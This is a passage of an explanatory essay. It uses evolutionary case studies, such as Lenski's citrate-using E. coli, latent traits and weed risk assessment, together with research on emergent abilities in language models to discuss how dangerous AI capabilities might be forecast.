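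Other evidence favours several origins for nodules. The Florida Museum describes research showing that the receptors plants use to recognise the bacteria evolved this function independently in different lineages. *Self-fertilizing crops* (2025) says the evolution of nodules is still debated. The grasses are therefore stronger evidence for a precursor, because biologists agree that C4 arose many times and can measure the leaf feature that seems to have come first.

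### Venom and virulence

Venom is closer to a dangerous capability than C4 or root nodules, which benefit the plants that have them and do people no harm. *Venom Before Specialisation* (2026) argues that venom in lizards and snakes developed through several stages, which are hidden when animals are classed only as venomous or non-venomous. An animal may produce toxic proteins, release them in its saliva, deliver them by biting, benefit from their effects and have specialised teeth. Evolution can add or remove each of these features separately. Two researchers may therefore disagree about whether an ancestor was venomous only because one of them requires specialised teeth. A model with a hidden precursor state improves on a yes-or-no classification, but that one extra state still covers many different stages.

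Some microbes may have become harmful to people by accident. Many bacteria that cause disease seldom spread from one patient to the next, so infecting a person is an evolutionary dead end for them. This makes it hard to explain their virulence (ability to cause serious illness) by natural selection in human patients. According to the coincidental evolution hypothesis, some of the relevant traits evolved for other purposes, such as surviving attacks by amoebae and other single-celled predators.

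Adiba, Nizak and colleagues (2010) tested this idea in *From Grazing Resistance to Pathogenesis*. They exposed 31 strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, some harmless and some associated with disease, to an amoeba that eats bacteria. Strains that resisted the amoeba tended to have more of the traits associated with virulence. The researchers suggest that resistance to predators may be an exaptation for causing disease.

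The result is a correlation among living strains, some of them closely related, so it can't show that resistance came first. *Escherichia coli Strains Display Varying Susceptibility to Grazing by the Soil Amoeba* (2023) reports a similar pattern among 368 samples from a cattle pasture. Samples from the group of strains that Adiba and colleagues had linked to resistance were again hard for the amoeba to eat, but there were only nine of them. Bacteria from populations that seemed to live permanently in soil also resisted the amoeba well, so resistance alone would be a poor way to identify strains that threaten people.

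*Adaptation to an Amoeba Host Leads to Pseudomonas aeruginosa Isolates* (2022) describes bacteria that became less virulent as they adapted to an amoeba. One possible reason is that a microbe that lives inside another organism for a long time may do better by harming it less. A forecaster who knew only that a bacterium had lived with amoebae could not tell whether it would become more or less virulent, because that depends on the kind of relationship they had.

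### Screening plants before they become weeds

Weber, Panetta and colleagues (2009) write in *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation* that most of Australia's weeds are foreign plants that people brought in on purpose for gardens and farms. Since 1997 the country has screened new plants with the Australian Weed Risk Assessment. This screening is one of the few cases in which a government regularly forecasts harm from other traits and acts on the result.

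An assessor answers up to 49 questions about a plant, including which climates it tolerates, how it reproduces and spreads its seeds, whether it is poisonous or thorny, and whether it has become a weed in other countries. Australia uses the total score to decide whether to accept the plant, reject it or evaluate it further.

Researchers have tested the questionnaire on plants whose later history they already knew. *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) compared its accuracy in six places. *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, 2008) reports that, on average, the questionnaire rejected 90% of major invaders and accepted 70% of plants that had not become invasive. At first it left 27% of plants undecided, but a second set of questions reduced that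 to 10%.

These are good results for a questionnaire, and they held up on islands and continents and in temperate and tropical climates. But they rely on more than precursors, because the question about other countries covers whether the plant has already done the harm that the assessor is trying to predict. This helps with a plant that has a long record abroad, but not with one that nobody has grown outside its native range. An AI developer can similarly learn from harm that a comparable model has caused, but no such evidence exists for the first model to acquire a dangerous capability.

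### Why most rejected plants could be harmless

In 1999 the ecologists Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune objected that even an accurate test performs badly when the outcome it predicts is rare. The frequency of the outcome before any testing is called the base rate. Suppose that 2% of the plants people want to import would become harmful, and that the test flags 90% of the harmful plants and 30% of the harmless ones. For 1,000 plants, the results would be:

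| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 294 | 686 | 980 |
| Total | 312 | 688 | 1,000 |

Of the 312 flagged plants, 18 (about 6%) are harmful and the rest are false alarms. The test's likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3, the same as for the imaginary precursor in the previous section, but the prior odds are now 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 9. A warning therefore raises the probability that a plant is harmful from 2% to only about 6%.

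The 30% rejection rate for harmless plants in this example is somewhat too high. Gordon found that the Australian system accepted 70% of harmless plants, but some of the rest were undecided rather than rejected. The share of rejected plants that are harmful would therefore be higher than 6%, though still low if the base rate is 2%.

Published tests can hide this problem, because researchers choose which plants to include. If half the plants in a test are known invaders, 75% of the flagged plants will be harmful, even though the system itself is no better. *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* reports that tests of the system differed in their base rates and in how much evidence assessors required before answering a question. A trial of AI warning signs would be distorted in the same way if it used mostly models already known to be dangerous.

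Defenders of the system reply that letting in a harmful plant does more damage than turning away a harmless one. In the example, Australia would turn away about 16 harmless plants for every harmful one it stopped. That is worthwhile if an invader does more than 16 times as much damage as the country loses by going without a harmless plant. A gardener who cannot buy one shrub can usually buy another, whereas a serious weed can spread over a wide area and cost farmers money every year. EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, cites an economic analysis suggesting that the Australian system's benefits would exceed its costs within a decade. Gordon cautions that accuracy figures alone do not show how such a system would affect importers in the United States.

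The test is also much better at clearing plants than at identifying harmful ones. Only 2 of the 688 cleared plants, or about 0.3%, would be harmful, compared with 2% of plants before the test. A country that wants to import plants quickly could let these in and focus on the other 312.

A second test would reduce the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 16 of the 18 harmful plants and 88 of the 294 harmless ones. About 16% of the plants that failed both tests would be harmful, though the country would miss 4 of the original 20 instead of 2. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because two questionnaires that both penalise fast growth, for example, will tend to flag the same harmless plants.

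## Evidence from evolution in the laboratory and in simulation

A family tree can suggest that leaf anatomy helped grasses evolve C4 photosynthesis, but biologists can't restart evolution from a grass that lived 30 million years ago to see whether it would happen again. With bacteria, they can freeze samples of a population as it evolves, thaw them years later and let evolution run again from the same point. In computer simulations, they can also change one condition at a time and count how often a new trait appears.

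### Twelve flasks and an unused food

On February 24, 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) describes the routine his laboratory has followed since. Researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid every day and freeze a sample every 75 days, or 500 generations. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can thaw them and compare them with their descendants.

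The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. The liquid they grow in also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) traces the citrate to a 1950 recipe, whose inventors had found that citrate helped penicillin kill bacteria. Later laboratories used the recipe for other purposes and never reduced the citrate.

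*E. coli* was already well equipped to use citrate. It has the enzymes to break citrate down inside the cell and a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate in from outside. But the cell turns that gene on only when there is no oxygen, and Lenski's flasks contain oxygen.

For 15 years the twelve populations evolved in much the same way. All of them became better at growing on glucose, quickly at first and then more slowly. Their cells became larger, and all twelve lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose. Extrapolating from the first few years would have correctly predicted most of this.

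On January 25, 2003, a member of the laboratory noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others. Every earlier case had turned out to be contamination, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Less than three weeks later, the flask was cloudy again. This time the researchers tested the bacteria and found that they descended from the original strain and could live on citrate.

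Frozen samples showed that some bacteria could use citrate before the culture turned cloudy. Blount reports tests of 1,280 bacteria from generations 30,000 to 33,000. The earliest citrate users were from generation 31,500, when they made up about 0.5% of the population. Their share rose for a while but had fallen back to about 1% at generation 33,000. The population went through almost seven generations a day, so the ability had existed for about eight months before anyone noticed it. An observer tracking the share of citrate users would have seen it fall shortly before they took over.

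### Potentiation, actualization and refinement

*Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020) divides the origin of a new trait into three phases. During potentiation, mutations accumulate that bring the trait within reach without producing it. During actualization, a mutation produces the trait, usually in a weak form. During refinement, natural selection improves the trait through further mutations.

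The actualizing mutation for citrate use copied a short stretch of DNA and placed the copy beside the original. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) describes how this put the silent *citT* gene under the control of a promoter, a DNA switch, that works when oxygen is present. The cell began to use an old transporter under new conditions, without gaining a new kind of protein. Blount calls this kind of change an exaptation.

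At first the bacteria gained little from citrate. For each citrate the transporter brings in, it pushes out a smaller molecule such as succinate, which is also food, so the cell gains six carbon atoms but loses four. The main mutation that improved citrate use turned on a second transporter gene, *dctA*, which lets the cell recover the succinate. The bacteria could then use up all the citrate every day, and the population grew several-fold.

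Researchers have since engineered both mutations into bacteria that are otherwise close to the original strain, and those bacteria use citrate fully. Citrate use therefore does not require the potentiating mutations. They mattered because, as the ability evolved, every intermediate stage had to survive competition with the other bacteria in the flask. A list of the components of an ability would leave such mutations out.

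The length of the refinement phase is also hard to predict. Blount and colleagues founded 24 new populations from *E. coli* that could use citrate and let them evolve for 2,500 generations, half of them with citrate as their only food. Most measures of growth improved, but many cells were dying, and some of the evolved bacteria competed worse than their ancestors even in the conditions they had evolved in. The bacteria were still badly suited to living on citrate, although it gave them a large supply of food.

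### Replaying evolution from the freezer

Citrate use might have taken so long to evolve because it required an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time. Or it might have depended on earlier mutations, in which case bacteria from late in the population's history should evolve it more readily than bacteria from early on.

Blount, Borland and Lenski tested this in experiments that they published in 2008 and that Blount reprints in his dissertation. They thawed bacteria from many points in the population's history, grew them in large numbers and looked for citrate users:

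| Starting bacteria | Cells tested | Citrate users found |
|---|---|---|
| Original strain | 8.4 trillion | 0 |
| 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations | 9 trillion | 0 |

Later clones produced citrate users rarely, but significantly more often than earlier ones. The researchers concluded that at least one potentiating mutation had occurred by generation 20,000. It had not simply raised the bacteria's overall mutation rate.

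By generation 20,000 the population had split into three lineages that coexisted in the same flask. Bacteria from all three could evolve citrate use in the replays, but those from the lineage that had originally evolved it did so more often. This suggests at least two potentiating changes, one that all three lineages shared and one that only the original citrate-using lineage had.

The original strain might have been able to produce citrate users even though none appeared among the replay's 8.4 trillion cells. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2.8 trillion. Each population produced trillions of new cells over 15 years, so a rate too low for the replay to detect could still matter in the full experiment. A safety test can likewise miss rare dangerous behaviour when it runs far fewer trials than the system will face in use.

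### What the earlier mutations did

Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, identified one of the potentiating mutations, which changed citrate synthase, an enzyme at the centre of the cell's metabolism. They first detected it at generation 25,000. At that time, the mutation helped *E. coli* eat acetate, not citrate. The bacterium releases acetate as waste while it grows on glucose, then eats the acetate when the glucose runs out.

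The team then restored the enzyme's original form in an early citrate user. With the mutated enzyme, turning on the citrate transporter did not harm the bacteria and may have helped them slightly. With the original enzyme, it delayed the start of growth each day for so long that competitors would almost certainly have wiped the bacteria out. The mutation that had improved acetate use was therefore a precursor of citrate use.

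The same mutation became harmful once the bacteria could use citrate fully. Several new mutations then arose independently in the enzyme and reduced its activity below the original level. Researchers who studied only the successful citrate users might have concluded that a less active enzyme led to citrate use, when a more active one had come first. Researchers studying C4 grasses had a similar problem, because the leaves kept changing after C4 evolved.

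Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, asked when the actualizing mutation would have been useful. They inserted an active copy of *citT* into bacteria from different times in the population's history. They then grew each altered strain together with an otherwise identical strain that lacked the active copy and measured which did better. For strains that represent the lineage leading to citrate use, the results were:

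| Time in the experiment | Effect of the active citrate gene on fitness |
|---|---|
| Original strain and early samples | +1.7% |
| About 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% |
| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4% (no clear effect) |
| From 29,000 generations | +2.4% |

The gene would already have helped slightly at the beginning, though the evidence for the original strain alone is weak because the measured benefit was 1.0%, close to the smallest difference such a test can detect. Later mutations made the gene harmful. Leon and colleagues tested 23 evolved strains and found that the gene reduced fitness in 11, including five in which it did so by more than 20%. Further mutations eventually removed the harm.

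Citrate use did not evolve in 1988, even though the gene would have helped a little then. Leon and colleagues attribute this to competition from other mutations. Early in the experiment, many of these improved growth on glucose by much more than 1% or 2%, so any bacterium with the citrate mutation would have lost to neighbours that had one of them. By generation 29,000 the population had used up most of the easy improvements. The citrate mutation's benefit had hardly changed since the start, but at 2.4% it was now among the largest still available.

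### Could anyone have measured potentiation in advance?

The test that Leon and colleagues used works on bacteria that cannot yet use citrate, so in principle it could serve as a forecast. But to run it, researchers would have needed to know which ability to look for and which gene could produce it.

Well before 2003, researchers could have known that the growth medium in Lenski's experiment contained citrate, because the recipe listed it. They could also have known that *E. coli* can evolve to use citrate. In 1982 the biologist Barry Hall reported an *E. coli* mutant that ate citrate in the presence of oxygen. By 1998 other researchers had identified the gene *citT* and shown that many active copies of it let *E. coli* grow on citrate. Blount writes that Lenski's laboratory considered it possible that citrate use would evolve, but made no special effort to test for it.

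If the laboratory had run the test every few thousand generations, the first result would have shown a tiny benefit at most. At 10,000 generations the gene would have been harmful, and a reasonable forecaster would have concluded that citrate use was becoming less likely. The same result at 20,000 generations would have made the forecaster more confident. The first clearly favourable result would have come at generation 29,000, about a year before the first known citrate users appeared.

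A year of lead time is useful, but the test result would have been hard to interpret without knowing how strong the competing mutations were. A benefit of 1.7% near the start led to nothing, while one of 2.4% at generation 29,000 preceded success. The benefit also fell below zero for roughly a third of the waiting time, although forecasters often assume that a precursor grows steadily until the new ability appears.

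General ability to grow on acetate would also have been a poor warning sign. Leon and colleagues report that nearly all twelve populations have mutations in two other genes that improve growth on acetate, yet only one population evolved citrate use. Because these mutations are so common, their likelihood ratio as a sign of citrate use is close to 1. Lasting mutations in citrate synthase were much rarer. Among the populations that kept the original low mutation rate, only one besides the citrate users had them. They are therefore a more promising sign, though researchers picked them out after learning which population had evolved citrate use.

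### Citrate use in weeks instead of years

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the 15-year wait was an artefact of how Lenski ran his experiment. They put *E. coli* in flasks where citrate was the only food, or where a little glucose or glycerol ran out quickly and left only citrate for the rest of the week. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, the fastest within about 12 generations.

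Their most useful comparison used the same concentration of citrate as Lenski's flasks, a small amount of other food, and a transfer to fresh liquid every week instead of every day. After nine weeks they had these results:

| Strain | Flasks that evolved citrate use |
|---|---|
| K-12, a common laboratory strain | 15 of 16 |
| B, the type from which Lenski's strain comes | 4 of 12 |
| REL606, Lenski's original strain | 6 of 12 |

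Half of the flasks with Lenski's own strain, REL606, therefore evolved citrate use in two months, while one of his twelve populations had done so in 15 years. The comparison is limited because the REL606 mutants used citrate only weakly, like the first citrate users at generation 31,500 rather than the bacteria that later clouded the flask. Five of the six successful flasks also contained glycerol, whereas Lenski's populations live on glucose.

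The genetic changes resembled those in Lenski's population. All four mutants whose DNA the team sequenced had extra copies of *citT*, and three also had the gene next to a new promoter. No flask evolved citrate use when the researchers deleted *citT* beforehand, but one did after 134 days when they deleted *dctA* instead.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues gave two main reasons for Lenski's long wait. First, bacteria with extra copies of *citT* have an advantage only in the hours after the glucose runs out, and the daily transfer to fresh glucose favours their competitors again. Second, Lenski's strain has a broken copy of a gene that normally helps turn on *dctA*, so it needs an additional mutation before it can recover succinate.

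Sandwalk (2016), a biology blog, reports that Blount and Lenski responded with a critique on Lenski's blog. Leon and colleagues later replied with measurements. They point out that when citrate is the only food, a cell without the mutation cannot reproduce, so the mutation is a huge advantage whatever other mutations the cell has. A delay of several hours before growth doesn't matter if the competitors never grow, and mutations that improve growth on glucose can't interfere. In their view, starvation hides the effect of history, so experiments that rely on it don't show that history was irrelevant under Lenski's conditions.

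In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), Minnich and Hovde do not accept this. They estimate that turning on *citT* has a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per cell and that the mutation affecting *dctA* has a chance of about 1 in a billion or less. The chance of both is then roughly 1 in 100 trillion, and they say Lenski's experiment had produced about 100 trillion cells by then. On this account, the wait was as long as chance alone would predict, and no potentiating mutation is necessary.

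Some of the evidence for potentiation is weaker than it looks. At a rate of 1 in 100 trillion, the 17 trillion early cells in the replays would produce only 0.17 citrate users on average, so finding none is unsurprising. The failure of the eleven other populations to evolve citrate use after 70,000 generations is also inconclusive. If all twelve populations had the same constant chance of evolving it, with one success expected among them by generation 31,500, there would be about a one in three chance that the remaining eleven would all fail from then until generation 70,000.

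Later clones succeeded more often in the replays, and reversing one old mutation made the citrate gene very harmful. Chance alone does not explain either result. Both come from direct comparisons under Lenski's conditions or close to them, and they support potentiation. Minnich and Hovde also predict that all twelve flasks would soon have evolved citrate use if Lenski had chosen K-12. Their experiments do not test this prediction, because they transferred the bacteria weekly.

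Part of the dispute was about words, such as whether the citrate users count as a new species or contain "new genetic information". The journalist Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, called the debate more about semantics than science. Forecasters don't need to settle those questions. Both sets of experiments support a more practical conclusion, that the waiting time depends on the selection applied as well as on the precursor. The same strain took years to evolve citrate use under one transfer schedule and weeks under another.

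Selecting directly for an ability can also test how close a population is to evolving it. If Lenski's laboratory had grown its strain in citrate for a few weeks in 1988, it would have learned that the strain was close to evolving the ability to use citrate, but not when that ability would appear in the main experiment. Similarly, AI researchers can train a copy of a model on a hazardous task and see how quickly it learns.

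### Latent traits in bacteria

Some new abilities appear at the same time as the trait that selection favours. Karve and Wagner's antibiotic experiments showed that *E. coli* can gain resistance to substances it has never encountered. They designed their study to find out what makes such latent traits common, and compared the supply of mutations with the complexity of the environment as possible causes.

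Researchers evolved populations of a normal bacterial strain and of a strain that mutates much faster, exposing some populations to one antibiotic and others to several. They then tried to grow the evolved bacteria in dozens of environments that were new to them. All the populations had become able to live in several of these. Populations that had evolved with more antibiotics could live in more of the new environments, but a higher mutation rate did not increase the number.

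DNA sequencing suggested that this was because many of the mutations had several effects at once, and the antibiotics determined which mutations spread. Faster mutation produced more mutations without changing which ones selection favoured.

In this experiment, unlike in the citrate case, a forecaster can measure something useful before any latent trait becomes visible, the variety of conditions the population has faced. That variety is a better guide to how many new abilities to expect than to which ones. Language models learn from extremely varied text and tasks, so by analogy they should have many latent abilities, but we can't infer from the analogy how many of those would be dangerous.

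### Simulated metabolisms and gene circuits

A computer can test thousands of simulated populations, far more than the few dozen a laboratory can handle. In *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, Barve and Wagner (2013) used simulations to study how often adapting to one food also brings the ability to live on others.

Barve and Wagner treated a metabolism as a list of chemical reactions. A computer can calculate whether those reactions can make everything a cell needs to grow from a given food. They generated many random lists from known reactions, kept only those that could support life on a chosen food, such as glucose, and tested these on 49 other foods. A typical metabolism required only to live on glucose could also live on about five other foods, and some could live on as many as 44.

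Nothing in the procedure had favoured the ability to use those other foods. The abilities came from the way metabolism is connected. Cells convert most foods into the same few intermediate molecules, so the reactions that process one food often include many of the steps needed to process another.

Hosseini and Wagner (2016), in *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, studied a smaller system, using calculations for every possible version of the core of metabolism, about a quadrillion in all, on each of ten foods. They too found that metabolisms able to live on one food could often live on others. Because the calculations covered every version, chance in sampling cannot explain the result.

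These figures probably overstate how many abilities a real cell could use. In the models, an extra reaction never does any harm, and every reaction is available whenever the cell needs it. Real cells turn genes off, as *E. coli* does with *citT*. Such a calculation would have correctly found that *E. coli* has the reactions needed to live on citrate, but it would not have indicated that the ability would take 15 years to appear.

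Similar hidden abilities exist in the networks that turn genes on and off. Payne and Wagner (2014), in *Latent phenotypes pervade gene regulatory circuits*, studied all of the more than 16 million possible circuits in a simple model with three genes. A circuit's function in this model is to settle into a particular pattern of active and inactive genes from a particular starting state. Most circuits with a single function also had latent patterns, which appeared when the circuit began from a different starting state. A test that always used the usual starting state would have missed them. Small genetic changes that preserved the main function also gave access to many more latent patterns.

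A circuit can therefore perform the same in every test of its normal function while its latent abilities change. Researchers have found that neural networks also reuse internal circuits for more than one task, but this doesn't show whether latent abilities are as common in those networks as in this model.

### Digital organisms and useful intermediate steps

Many complex abilities need several new parts, and evolution assembles them much more easily if the parts are useful before the whole ability exists. In one set of metabolic simulations, researchers examined 538 pairs of reactions and found that in 40% of them one reaction was useful alone, so selection could favour it first and the other later. In the remaining 60%, either the first reaction would have had to appear and survive without any benefit, or both would have had to appear together.

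In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested the importance of such steps directly. They used digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors. The programs compete for processing time, so those that copy themselves faster take over. The first program could only copy itself.

The researchers gave extra processing time to any program that performed one of nine logical operations on numbers. The hardest was "equals", which compares two strings of ones and zeros and marks every position where they match. The programs had only one basic logical instruction and had to use it at least five times, in the right arrangement, to perform "equals".

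| What the researchers rewarded | Populations that evolved "equals" |
|---|---|
| "Equals" and the eight simpler operations | 23 of 50 |
| Only "equals" | 0 of 50 |

Both sets of populations started from the same program and received the same reward for "equals", so the difference in outcome shows that rewarding the simpler operations made the complex one reachable.

No single simpler operation was essential, because when the researchers stopped rewarding any one of them, some populations still evolved "equals" by way of the others. A forecaster who had treated one operation as the necessary precursor would have missed those cases. Tracking how many of the simpler operations a population had mastered would have been better.

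The first program that could perform "equals" differed from its parent by only one or two mutations, although the ability depended on many earlier ones. In some lineages, one of those earlier mutations had been harmful when it occurred. So just before the new ability appeared, a program could look hardly different from its relatives, or even slightly worse.

The 23 successes, a rate of 46%, depended on the researchers' choices. They selected operations that build on one another and set the size of each reward. Different choices would have produced a different rate, so a population with the simpler operations does not have a 46% chance of evolving just any complex ability. The same caution applies to AI training, where developers decide which intermediate skills to reward, and a skill that is easy to score may get far more practice than a useful one that is hard to score.

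### Abilities that are not on the list

Counting successes and failures requires a list of things to test. Barve and Wagner could discover that a metabolism lived on 44 unexpected foods because those foods were among the 50 they had chosen. If it could also have broken down a plastic or made a poison, their calculations would not have shown it. The digital organisms could earn rewards only for nine operations, so a program that did something else of interest would have received nothing for it.

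No list of abilities is complete, however long, but a varied one gives a rough idea of how many it leaves out. If Karve and Wagner's bacteria can live in several of a few dozen new environments, they can probably live in some untested ones too, provided that those resemble the tested ones.

Lenski's laboratory used a different kind of check, the cloudiness of each flask. Cloudiness shows how many bacteria are present, and it rises whenever they find more food of any kind. This let the researchers notice, at a routine glance, a change that no one was specifically testing for. However, they noticed it only after the bacteria had become good at using citrate, and they first suspected contamination.

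## Do AI abilities appear suddenly or smoothly?

In Lenski's experiment, the bacteria's ability to use citrate seemed to appear suddenly when a flask turned cloudy, but it had evolved months earlier. Language models' scores on some tests stay near zero across several model sizes and then rise sharply, and researchers disagree about whether these jumps also hide earlier progress. If the underlying skills improve steadily, better measurement could give warning of a dangerous capability, but otherwise tests on weaker models may give none.

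### The case for sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extending the trend from smaller models.

One example was a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero as their training computation grew more than a thousandfold. The score then rose sharply in a model with 68 billion parameters, trained with about 10²³ calculations. OpenAI's GPT-3 models showed the same pattern, but their score rose at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² calculations. A LaMDA model trained with that much computation still failed, so computation alone did not determine when the ability appeared.

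Wei and colleagues then sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests written by many different researchers. Their lists contain the following numbers of tasks:

| How scores changed as models grew | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Improved steadily | 58 |
| Stayed near chance, then rose clearly | 67 |
| Stayed near chance in every model | 45 |
| Followed another pattern, or had too little data | 40 |

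Two of the researchers did the sorting by judgement, because "near chance" has no exact boundary. They found no clear rule for which kinds of task would show a sudden rise. Some of the earliest examples came from arithmetic, yet mathematical tasks were less likely than many others to show one.

On 42 of the 67 tasks where performance rose suddenly, the rise appeared only with PaLM, a later family of Google models. The largest PaLM model took about eight times as much computation to train as the largest GPT-3 model. But on 14 tasks, a medium-sized PaLM model succeeded where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had failed, possibly because of better training data or changes in design.

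Experts can also misjudge why a score stays flat. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. PaLM later passed the test with the same basic design and more computation. The 45 tasks that every model failed in 2022 included writing Python programs, which language models now do routinely.

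### Steady progress behind an all-or-nothing score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. In an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities.

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right, so a single wrong token costs the model everything. A long task with many steps works the same way. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then:

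**Chance of completing the task = pⁿ**

For a task with 20 steps, this gives:

| Chance that each step succeeds | Steps right, on average | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.70 | 14 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 19.6 | 67% |

Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and has the same independent chance p of getting each one right. When p rises from 0.8 to 0.98, the model gets fewer than four more steps right on average, but its chance of completing the task rises from 1% to 67%. At p = 0.7, it gets an average of 14 steps right but completes only about one task in 1,250, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 such tasks.

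Forecasters could predict this kind of jump by measuring the model's success on individual steps. The model completes half of its tasks once p reaches about 0.966, so a forecaster who knows how fast p is rising can estimate when that will happen.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the steps are not independent. In an extreme case, a model might get every step right on 80% of problems and every step wrong on the others. Its success rate would then be 80% on each step and also 80% on the whole task, although the formula gives 1% for the whole task. When mistakes cluster like this, the real rise is more gradual than the formula predicts.

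To test their explanation, the researchers had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they required a perfect answer, scores on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the same answers improved smoothly. They also generated extra test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Finally, they made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

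Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade, both all-or-nothing. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the scores cause the jumps, because BIG-Bench relies heavily on those scores. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) assembled BIG-Bench results for a different purpose in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* and kept only those that used one of these two scores or a third that measures overlapping text, which left 93% of their data. If most tasks use all-or-nothing scores, most jumps will appear under those scores whatever causes them. The experiments that rescored the same answers are better evidence.

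### One missing part

A jump can also happen when most of an ability is already in place. Suppose a task has five parts, and a model succeeds at each of the first four with probability 0.9 but at the fifth with probability only 0.02. Its chance of completing the task is 0.9⁴ × 0.02, or about 1%. If its probability on the fifth part rises to 0.9, that chance becomes 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Another model might have the same overall score for a different reason:

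| Model | Chance of success at each part | Whole task now | Whole task if one of the weakest parts rises to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part missing | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.02 | 1.3% | 59% |
| All parts weak | 0.42 for each | 1.3% | 2.8% |

A forecaster who sees only the overall score cannot tell these models apart, although one is a single improvement away from succeeding most of the time. Averaging the parts can also mislead. If the first model's four strong parts rose from 0.9 to 0.99, its average would rise from 0.72 to 0.80, but it would still complete only about 2% of tasks. The forecaster would have to measure the fifth part separately to know what was holding the model back.

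The silent citrate gene in *E. coli* was a missing part of this kind. In AI, a new tool or a human helper could supply the missing part without any new model.

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, is a real example. To do well, a model must know the material and reply in the required format. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute the sudden rise in MMLU scores to the format requirement. A model that has learned a lot of history or law can still score zero if it never gives a valid answer.

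Wei and colleagues suggested studying such cases with artificial tasks made of several smaller ones, so that researchers could see how each part improves and when a model begins to succeed at the whole task. This is harder with a real hazard because someone first has to identify the parts. A model could score well on every listed part of a cyberattack and still fail at the attack because of a part nobody thought to test.

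### Why smoother scores do not settle the matter

For a dangerous capability, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. A program meant to break into a computer usually fails, and does no harm, if it gets only 19 of its 20 steps right. Schaeffer and colleagues' work suggests that a forecaster should track the individual steps, but the forecaster must still convert progress on them into a chance of full success. This is simple when the chance is pⁿ, but nobody knows the formula for most real tasks.

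Wei and colleagues had already run into this difficulty. For six tasks on which small LaMDA models scored near chance, they calculated a smoother measure based on the probability the model gave to the right answer. This measure improved well before the ordinary score did, but they could not use it to predict the model size at which the ordinary score would start to rise.

An all-or-nothing score can also make a model look safer than it is. A model that gets one step wrong fails the whole task, but a skilled attacker might be able to correct that step. Scoring each step separately would measure this risk better.

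Some smooth measures improve even when a model has learned nothing about the task. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that is always certain of the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model is better than chance at identifying the right answer. If larger models are merely less overconfident, a graph of their Brier scores will still show smooth progress.

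Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made this criticism in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They argued that on the four tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues had made jumps disappear, only the largest model did better than guessing. That part of their argument is uncertain because it depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues had adjusted the scores.

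Du and colleagues also trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared each model's test scores with its pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For example, a loss of 2.2 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%.

On 8 of their 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other 4, models of every size did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The researchers repeated the analysis with smoother measures on the two of these tests that were sets of exam questions. The probability of the right answer began to rise at the same loss, which was also where the Brier score first became better than 0.75.

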